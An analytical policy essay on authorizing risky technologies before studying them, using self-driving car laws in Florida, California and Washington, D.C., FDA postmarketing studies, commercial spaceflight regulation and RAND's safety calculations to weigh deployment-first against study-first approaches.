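# Authorizing risky technology first and studying it later: what the mandated studies changed, and what this means for frontier AI

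## What it means to authorize a technology first and study it later

In 2012 a Florida law, the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 1207* (2012), allowed manufacturers to test self-driving cars on public roads from 1 July of that year. In the same section, legislators ordered the state's Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles to report by 12 February 2014, nineteen months after testing became legal, on what further rules safe testing and operation might need. Governments have authorized many other risky technologies first and studied them later, including gene and cell therapies, drones and new kinds of financial service. They must now decide whether to do the same with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

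An authorization is the legal act, by statute or under one, that lets people use a technology outside a laboratory or a closed trial. A mandated study is a study, report or evaluation that a law or a regulator requires as part of an authorization. Lawmakers can tie the permission to the study with a trigger, a rule that sets in advance what happens to the permission if the study fails, reports harm or never arrives. They can also add a sunset clause, which ends a law or permission on a set date unless somebody renews it. Without either one, the permission continues until somebody acts to end it.

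Florida's law had neither. If the department had missed its deadline, or had found the cars dangerous, the permission would have stood until the legislature passed another law. Legislators also had a study-only bill, the Florida Senate's *SB 1768* (2012), which directed the department to write the report but authorized nothing. Senators set it aside on 9 March 2012 and passed the House bill instead. According to a Florida Senate summary, the vote on the House bill was 40–0 in the Senate and 112–0 in the House.

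Before it was enacted, the House bill was changed to let more people operate autonomous cars and to require less of the study. The original draft, the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1207* (2012), listed matters for the report to cover, including safety requirements and a duty on manufacturers to certify that their technology met them. A later version, summarized by staff of the Florida House of Representatives, still required the report to contain recommended legislation and proposed rules, and it allowed only manufacturers' staff and contractors to operate the cars, for testing. The enacted text requires only recommendations, and it lets anyone with a driver's license operate a car in autonomous mode. The legislature also gave the department no money for the work. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2012), the cost would be covered by "existing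 resources".

### Two kinds of mandated study

Florida's study was a report to the legislature, a type of study that an agency or outside body must submit to lawmakers. Medicine mostly relies on maker-run studies, which the company selling the product must carry out to keep its permission.

Since 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had broad power to order drug makers to run safety studies. The FDA's draft guidance *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019) describes how this power works. The agency can order a study when it approves a drug, or later if new safety information appears. The company must propose a timetable and report on its progress, and the FDA measures delays against the original dates even if the company revises them. A company that breaks these requirements without good cause may not ship the drug across state lines. It also risks fines, which start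 at up to $250,000 per violation and can reach $10 million in a single proceeding.

The difference first affects access to data. A company running its own trial has all the data, and FDA inspectors can look at the underlying records. Outsiders get much less. The FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* explains that anyone may ask for the study plan or the final report, but the agency may refuse or black out parts because the contents can be proprietary. An agency reporting to a legislature has no stake in the product, but it knows only what it can collect. Florida's law required testers to give the department proof of $5 million in insurance, but not records of mileage, software failures or near misses, which anyone assessing the safety of the tests would want to see.

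Who receives a study also determines who has to act on it. The FDA receives the results of a manufacturer's study and already has the power to respond, for instance by requiring a new warning on the label. A legislature that receives a report has to negotiate and pass a bill in order to respond, and no rule requires its members to do so.

The maker-run study is less of a safeguard than it may sound, though. A company faces penalties for failing to do the study, but not for a bad result, which the agency must weigh case by case. When the FDA lists a requirement as "fulfilled", it means the company has met the requirement's terms, whether the drug did well or badly.

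### Neighboring arrangements

A medicine is usually approved only after full testing. US federal drug law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New drugs*, bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* describes the successively larger trials through which a company gets that approval, so most of the learning comes first. The difference between studying first and authorizing first is a matter of degree, since the FDA can approve a fully tested drug and still order a study of a rare side effect. The order is clearly reversed when a product is authorized while it is still uncertain whether it works at all. This happens under accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the US market based on a measure thought likely to predict benefit, and under Japan's time-limited conditional approvals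 for cell and gene therapies.

A closed pilot limits the technology to chosen participants under an organizer's control. Clinical trials are a familiar example. The National Academies note that the FDA has statutory authority to step in when it cannot confirm that a trial avoids unreasonable risk to patients. Florida's legislators required testers of self-driving cars to have a human operator on board on public roads, but not on a closed course. Unlike the people on a closed course, a cyclist on a public road has not agreed to take part in the test.

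Sometimes a technology is not regulated at all. New Hampshire had no law on testing or operating self-driving cars in early 2017, when *Developing Autonomous Vehicle Policy in New Hampshire* (Libby, Kamath and Rao, 2017) surveyed state bills for the state's legislators. The paper said that self-driving cars can operate without restriction where no such law exists. New Hampshire's legislators had turned down a study committee in 2013, mainly because the subject seemed premature.

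Florida had started from a similar position. Its legislature found in the 2012 law that the state did not "prohibit or specifically regulate" the technology. The law therefore authorized something that was not forbidden, and added legal certainty, some conditions and the report. A legislature that wants to be able to stop a technology by withdrawing permission needs an underlying prohibition. If the FDA withdraws a drug's approval, the general ban on unapproved drugs applies again and sales must stop, but if Florida had simply repealed its law, the cars would have gone back to being unregulated.

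Routine monitoring after approval relies on incident reports, which are accounts of specific harms or near misses that makers, operators or users send to a regulator. Drug companies must report every serious and unexpected reaction, and doctors and patients may send reports too. Unlike in a mandated study, nobody collecting these reports has framed a question, chosen a comparison group or set a date for an answer. The FDA acknowledges that it cannot calculate how often a reaction occurs, because its databases do not record how many people took a drug. People also underreport reactions, then send in a rush of reports after bad publicity. The reports are most useful for detecting rare reactions that start soon after a patient begins taking a drug and seldom happen otherwise, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction.

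Monitoring is best thought of as a source of data that a study may use. US drug law builds in that relationship. Before the FDA can order a drug's maker to run a safety study, it must find that incident reports and its own surveillance of electronic health records will not answer the question. It can order a clinical trial only if it finds that a less demanding study will not be enough.

### Collingridge's dilemma

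In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem facing anyone deciding when to permit a technology. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

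Between authorization and study, the technology becomes entrenched. Firms build factories, customers change their habits, and other industries come to depend on the product. Parson adds a political reason in the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and concrete, and particular people can capture them, while the harms tend to arrive late and be spread thinly across everyone. The people with the most to lose from a restriction therefore tend to know who they are well before the people it would protect do.

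Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. He used the term "control cost" for what it takes to correct a mistaken decision, and he thought it was high for technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital requirements and specialized infrastructure. On this account, a state that allows a few dozen test cars can change its mind fairly easily, but will find it far harder once commuters and insurers have adapted to driverless taxis.

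Authorizing a technology together with a study is an attempt to escape the dilemma. Real use produces information that no laboratory can, and the study is supposed to collect it while the technology is still easy to control. For that to work, the findings have to reach someone able and willing to act on them before the technology becomes entrenched. But the use that supplies the evidence also increases the number of people who want to keep using the technology, so a slow study can make its own findings harder to apply.

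The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. Parson points out that a new technology may do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand, so regulators know what to measure before the first one is sold. In civil aviation and nuclear power, knowledge of rare disasters is poor, but control is strong because a limited number of competent operators run the systems with layers of redundant safeguards. The hard cases are those in which the mechanism of harm is new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, or in which the harm depends on how people use a general capability. Parson also counts loosely bounded technologies, including artificial intelligence, among the hard cases. Legislators can specify in the statute what a mandated study should measure if they know how the technology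 might hurt people, but otherwise they are asking someone to find out how it might.

### Four questions and five degrees of constraint

The cases differ so much that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. What did the authorization permit, for whom and where?
2. Who had to study the effects?
3. What data could they get?
4. What followed from the findings?

An authorization can be broader than it first appears. Florida's testing section seems cautious because it requires a human operator and $5 million of insurance. The section on ordinary operation has neither requirement, and it treats whoever engages the system as the operator, even if that person is not in the car.

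Collingridge's worries about expert bias are useful for judging who conducts a study and with what data. He thought bias goes undetected when one side of a dispute can pay for more expertise, when a few authorities dominate a field, or when official secrecy shields key facts from criticism. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. They also fault Collingridge for never explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over decisions. Many mandated studies have the same gap, because they give roles to the company, the agency and the legislature but not to affected people such as cyclists.

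Deployment counts as constrained when the findings of a study, or the failure to deliver one, reduce what people may do with the technology or add to what they must do in order to use it. This comes in degrees, from the strongest to none:

- Permission ended: people may no longer sell or use the technology.
- Permission narrowed: use continues for fewer people, places or purposes.
- Permission delayed: a wider permission that was due or expected has to wait for evidence.
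- Conditions added: use continues on the same scale under new duties, such as a warning label, extra training or regular data returns.
- Nothing changed: the permission stands as it was, or grows.

Florida belongs at the bottom of the list because the department proposed no change to the law in its seven-page report and legislators later widened the permission, as Dahdah recounts in *An Attempt To Control What Controls Itself*. But an unchanged permission does not by itself show that a study failed. A good study of a safe technology should leave the permission alone. The same outcome can also come from a study that had no means of detecting harm, or from one that detected harm that nobody acted on. Restrictions at the top of the list can also have causes other than the study, since companies withdraw products that sell badly and regulators tighten rules after a widely reported crash. A restriction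 counts in favor of the mandated study only if the study, or its absence, helped bring the restriction about.

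## The case for deploying first

Some defenders of new technology think most inventions should need no permission, and that when permission is needed, governments should rarely make it wait for a study. They call this permissionless innovation. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) describes it as letting people experiment with new technologies and business models by default, and dealing with any problems later. Under this approach, anyone who wants to stop an experiment in advance has to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Thierer wrote the book at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, and now argues for the idea at the R Street Institute, a think tank.

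Thierer accepts some precaution. Governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and he accepts that they might act early against other harms that are probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He also finds it easier to argue for prudence about human cloning and genetic experimentation. But he thinks most technologies fall well short of this threshold, and that trial and error will solve the safety problems of self-driving cars.

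The argument has three premises: rules written early fit a technology badly, delay costs lives or welfare, and some facts about a technology emerge only when people use it.

### Early rules and lost time

Thierer illustrates the problem with early rules through Free World Dialup, an American company that offered free voice calls over the internet in the early 2000s. Its lawyers asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that telephone regulations did not apply to it, and the commission agreed after eighteen months. Meanwhile, Skype's founders, who were based abroad, went ahead without asking, and Free World Dialup never caught up. The story comes from the company's own lawyer, and it is convenient for Thierer because the regulator found no reason to object, so the wait achieved nothing.

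The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, raised a similar worry in 2013, warning that premature regulation could slow the development of safer vehicles. Carp (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes that warning in a discussion of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. A rule that tries to anticipate a technology may push developers toward the wrong design. But Carp also sees drawbacks in writing no new rules. Older laws stay in force, some ill-suited to driverless cars, and the public may lose confidence in the technology's safety. He therefore favors rules designed from the start to be revised.

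Thierer proposes giving every new technology rule a sunset clause of eighteen months to two years, so that the restriction lapses if lawmakers do nothing. Experimental legislation instead puts the sunset clause on the permission, which expires unless lawmakers renew it.

The harm from delay is easy to overlook because much of it consists of things that nobody got to build or use. Thierer's main example is the internet, which was closed to commerce until the early 1990s. The people who imposed the restriction probably could not imagine what it was preventing, which became apparent only when the restriction ended.

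In medicine, the people harmed by delay are easier to identify. The Right to Try movement campaigns to let terminally ill patients take drugs that the FDA has not approved. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, written by a Mercatus colleague of Thierer's, objects to making dying cancer patients wait for permission to try "life-extending drugs". Calling the drugs "life-extending" assumes they work, which is what the trials are supposed to test. Still, these patients have a better claim to early access than a car company does, because they volunteer to take the risk themselves and may die before the trials finish.

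### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

The most rigorous argument that some facts about a technology emerge only when it is used comes from RAND, an American research organization. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

The calculation started with the record of human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance of a death in any given mile was therefore 0.0000000109, and the chance of no death was 1 minus that number.

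Suppose that a self-driving fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. To find the chance that the fleet drives *n* miles without a death, multiply the chance for a single mile by itself *n* times. The result shrinks as the miles add up. Kalra and Paddock looked for the distance at which it falls to 5%:

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109). For a number this small, ln(1 − 0.0000000109) is almost exactly −0.0000000109, so:

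*n* ≈ −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

If the fleet drives 275 million miles without killing anyone, its makers can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. Human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths over that distance. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a 5% chance of causing none, and a deadlier fleet would have a smaller chance. The 95% figure comes from this calculation and is not the probability that the cars are safe.

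A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, the minimum distance for the safety test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test, since it would have only a 22% chance of driving the original 275 million miles without a death.

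It takes far longer to show that cars are better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock worked out the miles, and the years for the same hundred cars, for deaths and for two more common outcomes:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
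| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate is 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The required distance in the last row grows quickly as the gap between the two rates shrinks, roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If the cars were 5% better than human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

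*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND's billion-mile estimates for relying on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from an exact formula. It also has limited force against the 11-billion-mile figure, because Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only above 30 deaths, and a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would be expected to have about 99 over that distance.

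No closed test could supply this evidence. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years, less than half of one percent of the minimum. Finishing in one year would take about 1,250 cars running around the clock, which is already a sizable deployment. In a longer test, developers would keep changing the software, and an old version's record is only limited evidence about the new one.

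Miles on a private track would not be equivalent to miles on public roads. Engineers can test an air bag in a laboratory because they can define and recreate the conditions in which it has to work. A self-driving car has to handle whatever other people do on the road, which its designers cannot fully list in advance. Simulations and staged scenarios help with particular hazards, but Kalra and Paddock thought uncertainty would remain.

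### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

Even if nobody can prove self-driving cars safe beforehand, regulators still have to decide how safe the cars must appear before going on sale. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017) compared allowing consumer use once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model behind the calculations. Users choose how fast total driving grows, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, when self-driving cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them, and how much extra travel they bring. They also choose how safe self-driving cars are at first, how they improve, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model then calculates annual deaths with and without self-driving cars. Because it takes these inputs as given, its results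 are only as good as the users' assumptions.

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that RAND examined. In one, cars 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

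*Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (Canadian Underwriter, 2017) reports that researchers estimated early deployment could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run in any of the futures they considered.

Most of the benefit, then, comes late. The first cars save relatively few people because there are few of them and they are only slightly safer than human drivers. The large totals assume that people take decades to switch, so a late start delays everything after it, and that cars improve faster once they are in wide use. RAND found that waiting might do no harm if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but judged this implausible. That judgment may well be right, but it did not come from the model, and much of the case for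 early deployment depends on it.

The 10% threshold is also hard to verify. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that a fleet's death rate is 10% below the human rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator who follows the early policy therefore cannot know in advance whether the cars meet the threshold. If they turn out to be 10% worse than human drivers, early deployment causes extra deaths until someone notices. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had become safer than a human driver.

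The headline number makes the researchers seem less cautious than they were. Kalra said that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all, and that the right policy probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, Groves said the technology might go "on ice for 20 years" if the public was unprepared for deaths. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president and co-founder of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

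### Whether learning requires unrestricted use

RAND's arithmetic is a good argument for putting self-driving cars into real traffic before anyone is sure how safe they are, but it does not show that everyone should be able to buy one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that pilot studies might be an essential step before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also wanted regulations with scheduled safety reviews and requirements that change in response to the findings.

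Kalra defended early deployment by comparing self-driving cars to new human drivers, whom we let onto the road with modest skills because they need practice. But learner drivers usually start under supervision, and many places restrict them for a while after they pass their test. A regulator could similarly limit self-driving cars to certain cities, speeds or weather, and relax the limits as evidence on injuries and crashes comes in. By RAND's figures, that evidence can start to be useful after a few million miles. But a fleet small enough to seem cautious is too small to measure the death rate, so those who favor deploying first are right that a regulator who insists on knowing that rate has to permit a lot of driving first.

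Somebody also has to record the miles driven and the crashes, and make both available to people who can do the comparison. Without the mileage, a crash count can't be turned into a rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) noted in a review covering data to 2024 that the US had no national requirement to report miles driven. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but other operators release very limited figures or none. A reporting requirement would conflict little with permissionless innovation, since Thierer says that where regulation is necessary, disclosure is generally better than more restrictive rules.

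Even with complete records, a fleet could drive safely for hundreds of millions of miles and still carry a risk that those records don't show. The 275-million-mile calculation treats each mile as independent, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that one defective update, or a power cut that disables traffic signals, could cause a cluster of severe crashes in cars that had driven safely until then. Human drivers seldom all fail at once.

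Another objection is that if early self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers for a while, people on the road today bear the added risk so that people on the road later are safer. Koopman and Widen call this a transfer of risk and consider it ethically controversial. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Schneier quotes a critic who compares it to drug testing, where a company whose trial injures patients cannot excuse itself by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) suggests that society might also reject a technology that cut total deaths but killed more cyclists.

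The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Before deployment, a company cannot show that its cars are as safe as human drivers, and a critic usually cannot show that they are not. Thierer would let the company proceed. The RAND calculation explains why neither side has the evidence, but it cannot settle whether the company should have to wait for it.

### Liability, recalls and reputation

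Thierer replies that society already has ways to correct mistakes without commissioning a study. Under tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, a company can sell a dangerous product without asking permission, but it has to pay for the damage if a court finds it liable. A victim can argue that the company was careless, sold a product with a defective design, or failed to warn of a danger. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to make products safer before anybody sues. Thierer cites John Villasenor, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, who found that courts have generally handled new products well. Companies also have reputations to protect, and carmakers have jointly drawn up practices for securing internet-connected cars against hackers.

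Recalls, in which a manufacturer repairs or replaces a defective product voluntarily or on a regulator's order, can correct a fault faster than a lawsuit. One of Koopman and Widen's examples is inspired by a Tesla recall over cars that rolled through stop signs. It doesn't take hundreds of millions of miles of data to know that a car should stop at a stop sign. An advantage of correcting errors after the fact is that a court or regulator can deal with a specific fault without knowing whether the fleet as a whole is safer than human drivers. Lawsuits can also produce evidence, since courts can make companies hand over internal records, although a private settlement may keep those records from everyone else.

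This works best when the harm is visible and easy to trace. A car crash happens at a known time and place, and the victim usually knows which car was involved. But when a patient develops a common cancer years after receiving a new therapy, the patient and their lawyer may never learn whether the therapy caused it. Only a comparison between many treated and untreated people can reveal such harm. Small increases in a familiar danger are also hard to detect. If a driverless fleet kills 10% more people than human drivers would, each death may look like an ordinary accident, and no single case will reveal the excess. In a study, researchers would at least be looking for the excess, though they might still miss it because detecting it would require so many miles of driving.

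Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Florida's $5 million insurance requirement for testers might cover one serious crash, but it would cover little of the damage if a bad update caused hundreds of them.

Finally, victims have to be able to sue, and the law sometimes prevents this. Thierer strongly supports Section 230, the 1996 US provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. He argues that the threat of lawsuits would have stifled many of today's websites, and that the law should hold the offending users responsible instead. That may be good policy for the internet, but it removes much of the pressure he relies on elsewhere to make companies correct their mistakes. A government that gives a technology's makers such protection and requires no study has to depend on reputation and whatever other rules apply.

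## The case for studying first

Someone can accept RAND's calculation of how far self-driving cars must be driven to show that they are safe and still want evidence before permission. The main reason is political. By the time a study of a permitted technology is finished, so many people may depend on it that a legislature will not act even on clearly bad results.

### How a permission gains defenders

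Before a legislature permits a technology, the technology's supporters are mostly companies and customers who hope to benefit from it. After the legislature permits it, investors pay for factories or fleets, employees take jobs, and some customers may sell their cars. They can then tell legislators exactly what they would lose under a restriction.

Legislative procedure adds to this advantage. A bill usually has to get past a committee, a vote of the full legislature and an executive who can veto it, and its opponents need to stop it only once. This favors caution when a technology is illegal until the law permits it, but favors the technology once it has been authorized. In Washington, D.C., one committee chair held up a robotaxi bill for months by not giving it a hearing. If the city had already allowed robotaxis, a chair who liked them could have done the same to a bill to remove them.

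Companies start lobbying well before they have full permission to operate. Waymo expanded its lobbying in D.C. when it was still only testing cars there with a person at the wheel. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it put two outside lobbying firms on retainers of $10,000 a month each, listed eight current or former Waymo officials among its lobbyists, and encouraged supporters to write to city hall.

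Permission can also shift the burden of proof to the regulator, as it would have under the D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that failed in November 2026. A company could apply for a commercial permit after 180 days and 250,000 miles of testing in the city. If its application was complete and its testing record in good standing, the District Department of Transportation (DDOT) could refuse only if it determined that the cars would be riskier than a human driver of average competence. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would average about half a reported crash per 250,000 miles, so DDOT could learn little from either a clean record or a single crash. It could also look at the company's record in other cities, which would help it judge Waymo more than a newcomer. If the evidence was inconclusive, DDOT would have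 to grant the permit.

Taking a permit away would have been slower. DDOT would have had to give written notice, consider the company's reply and allow time for repairs. If the company appealed and the hearings office did not hear the case within 90 days, the penalty would be reversed. But the bill favored DDOT at the hearing, where the office could dismiss the case only on clear and convincing evidence that the company's cars were not unreasonably risky.

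An example with invented numbers shows how much the case for studying first depends on entrenchment. Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of doing 100 units of good a year and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm a year. A two-year study will reveal which it does, and the decision matters for ten years.

- If the government studies first, it gets nothing for two years, then eight years of benefit if the technology is good. The expected value is 0.7 × 8 × 100 = 560.
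- If it permits first, it gets an expected 40 units a year during the study, or 80 in total, and then the same 560. But it may fail to withdraw the permission after a bad result. If the chance of that failure is *e*, the expected loss is 0.3 × 8 × 100 × *e*, or 240*e*. The expected value is 640 − 240*e*.

Permitting first is better if *e* is below one third. If the harm were 200 units a year instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 4%. So two people who agree about a technology's likely benefits and dangers can still disagree about whether to permit it or study it first, if only one of them trusts the legislature to reverse itself.

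The last premise is that promising a study makes an authorization easier to pass. A legislator with doubts can vote for the bill expecting the legislature to revisit the problems later, although nothing obliges it to. It is hard to show that this has changed a particular vote. Florida's self-driving car law passed unanimously, and might well have done so without the promised report. But Congress has promised at least one study that clearly did not oblige anyone to act on it.

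### Commercial human spaceflight

The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 set the terms on which companies could fly paying passengers into space. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, could make rules to protect people on the ground. But for eight years, the act let it make rules to protect the people on board only against designs or practices that had already caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous close call. Companies had to warn passengers in writing about the risks and tell them that the government had not certified the vehicle as safe.

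Supporters called this a learning period because they expected the FAA to write better rules once it had flights to learn from. Congress later extended it to 2015, and then to October 2023. The second extension passed in 2015, a year after SpaceShipTwo, a passenger spacecraft being developed for Virgin Galactic, broke up on a test flight, killing the copilot. The law that extended the period also ordered an independent review of whether the industry and the government were ready for a safety framework that might include regulations.

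RAND's review, *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2023), advised letting the bar expire on schedule. Expiry would have let the FAA start developing rules with the industry, without itself imposing any. RAND thought this should happen gradually and with more resources for the agency. Congress instead extended the bar for a few months at a time, and then, in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, until 1 January 2028. By then the learning period, which was supposed to last eight years, will have lasted 23.

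The bar on regulation would have expired each time unless Congress passed a law to extend it. Congress extended it even after the study it had commissioned advised against doing so.

Entrenchment may not explain all of this. Only a few companies were flying passengers, who had accepted the risk in writing, and legislators may have believed there were still too few flights to base good rules on. RAND's review was about whether the industry and the FAA were ready for regulation, and it did not find the flights unacceptably dangerous. Legislators might have found it harder to set aside a finding of serious harm.

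### Driverless trucks in California

California's legislators twice tried to put the study first, with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2023) and its successor, *Assembly Bill No. 2286* (2024). Both bills covered autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, including delivery trucks as well as tractor-trailers, and would have allowed companies to test and use them only with a trained human safety operator on board.

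To remove the operator, AB 2286 required several steps:

1. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) would report on the technology's performance and its effects on public safety and transport jobs. The report was due by 1 January 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever was later. AB 316, as amended in April 2023, had set the first of those dates a year earlier.
2. The report would recommend whether to remove, change or keep the requirement for a human operator.
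3. The legislature would hold an oversight hearing.
4. At least a year after the hearing, the DMV could issue permits for driverless trucks, but only if the legislature and the governor had expressly authorized it.

If testing had begun in 2027, the DMV could have taken until 2032 to report, which could have delayed driverless trucks until 2033 or later. The bill would also have given the DMV data by requiring manufacturers to report, within ten days, any collision that caused damage, injury or death. Each year, manufacturers would also have had to report disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system failed or a person had to take over for safety.

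This reverses the default in Florida's 2012 law, since without a report, the law would still have required a human in the cab. But the DMV had to write the report only "upon appropriation by the Legislature", and the bill stated only an intent to hold the hearing. A future legislature could have kept the restriction indefinitely by declining to pay for the study, without having to defend that choice on the evidence.

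Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 316 in 2023. According to Land Line's *State lawmakers in three states discuss autonomous truck legislation*, Newsom called the bill "unnecessary" because state law already let the DMV regulate autonomous vehicle testing and deployment. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, reintroduced the proposal as AB 2286 and argued that companies could still test and deploy their trucks anywhere in the state with an operator on board. Newsom vetoed that bill too. Delaware senators considered a similar rule, with a report due to the governor by 2029.

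After the veto, driverless trucks still could not operate on California's roads until the DMV wrote rules for heavy vehicles. The rules it proposed in April 2025 would let companies test with a safety driver, then test without one, and then apply to deploy, with at least 500,000 test miles required at each testing stage. Companies would still need evidence before getting full permission, but the DMV would decide instead of the legislature. A company could advance as soon as it had the miles and met the other requirements, without waiting for a report on jobs.

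Newsom's objection about who should decide has some merit, because a specialist agency can change a rule faster than a legislature can pass a bill. Someone worried about entrenchment would answer that companies can lobby an agency out of public view more easily than a legislature, and that the bills required elected officials to vote before anyone could remove the driver.

### The overdue study in Washington, D.C.

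D.C. had already published one study of self-driving cars when it ordered the study that became a political obstacle. A 2018 budget law required the first study, according to the Executive Office of Mayor Muriel Bowser. The District Department of Transportation hired a contractor, which brought in the engineering firm AECOM to do the analysis. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Study* records that the first study came out in April 2020, with recommendations on matters from public safety to city revenue.

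Later that year the D.C. Council passed a law that created a formal testing program and ordered DDOT to recommend how the city could safely accommodate deployment. Masley's *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?* gives the deadline as 1 October 2022, which DDOT missed by years. City officials blamed a spending freeze, but The 51st's *What's the deal with self-driving cars in D.C.?* found no explanation for why they had not finished the recommendations in 2023 or 2024.

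Existing law did not allow driverless service, but the council could have legalized it at any time without waiting for this report. The report became a precondition because Charles Allen, who chaired the council's transportation committee, wanted it before taking up legislation. Another council member introduced a legalization bill in July 2025, and Masley writes that Allen would not schedule a hearing on it until DDOT finished the report. Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025) reports that DDOT promised the study for that fall, then told Allen in September that it would be delayed until the new year.

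DDOT was also delaying the testing program. The 2020 law had opened the possibility of driverless testing, and DDOT proposed rules for a testing permit in 2024. A separate 2024 law requires a safety operator in the car at all times until DDOT makes that permit available. Allen blamed Mayor Muriel Bowser for the delay in issuing permits.

In April 2026 DDOT published *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, which was not the report the council had ordered. In it, Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed other places' laws and interviewed officials and companies, but made no recommendations. They did most of the work between July 2024 and March 2025, so the report was already dated when it came out. Axios' *D.C. to release major robotaxi study this summer* (2026) highlighted, among other findings, that cities had no established best practice to follow. DDOT (2026) said a report on legislation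 and implementation would follow in the summer.

Allen introduced a bill on 1 May without waiting for it. The bill would have given DDOT 60 days after the law took effect to offer a driverless testing permit and 180 days to offer a commercial one. Each company could have run no more than 200 cars until DDOT approved a plan covering issues such as parking and empty trips. Companies would have reported their mileage and crashes every quarter, and DDOT would have published the reports with confidential material removed.

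*Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) describes the daylong hearing in July. Fischer and Reinstein work at Holland & Knight, a law firm, and Waymo was paying the firm's lobbyist. Companies objected to the fleet cap, the tax of 15 cents a mile and the ban on paid rides until 2028. Labor unions and rideshare drivers opposed the bill because of safety concerns and because about 35,000 gig workers might lose work. *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026) quotes an October post in which Janeese Lewis George, the presumptive next mayor, called rushing legalization "irresponsible" because of the threat to jobs.

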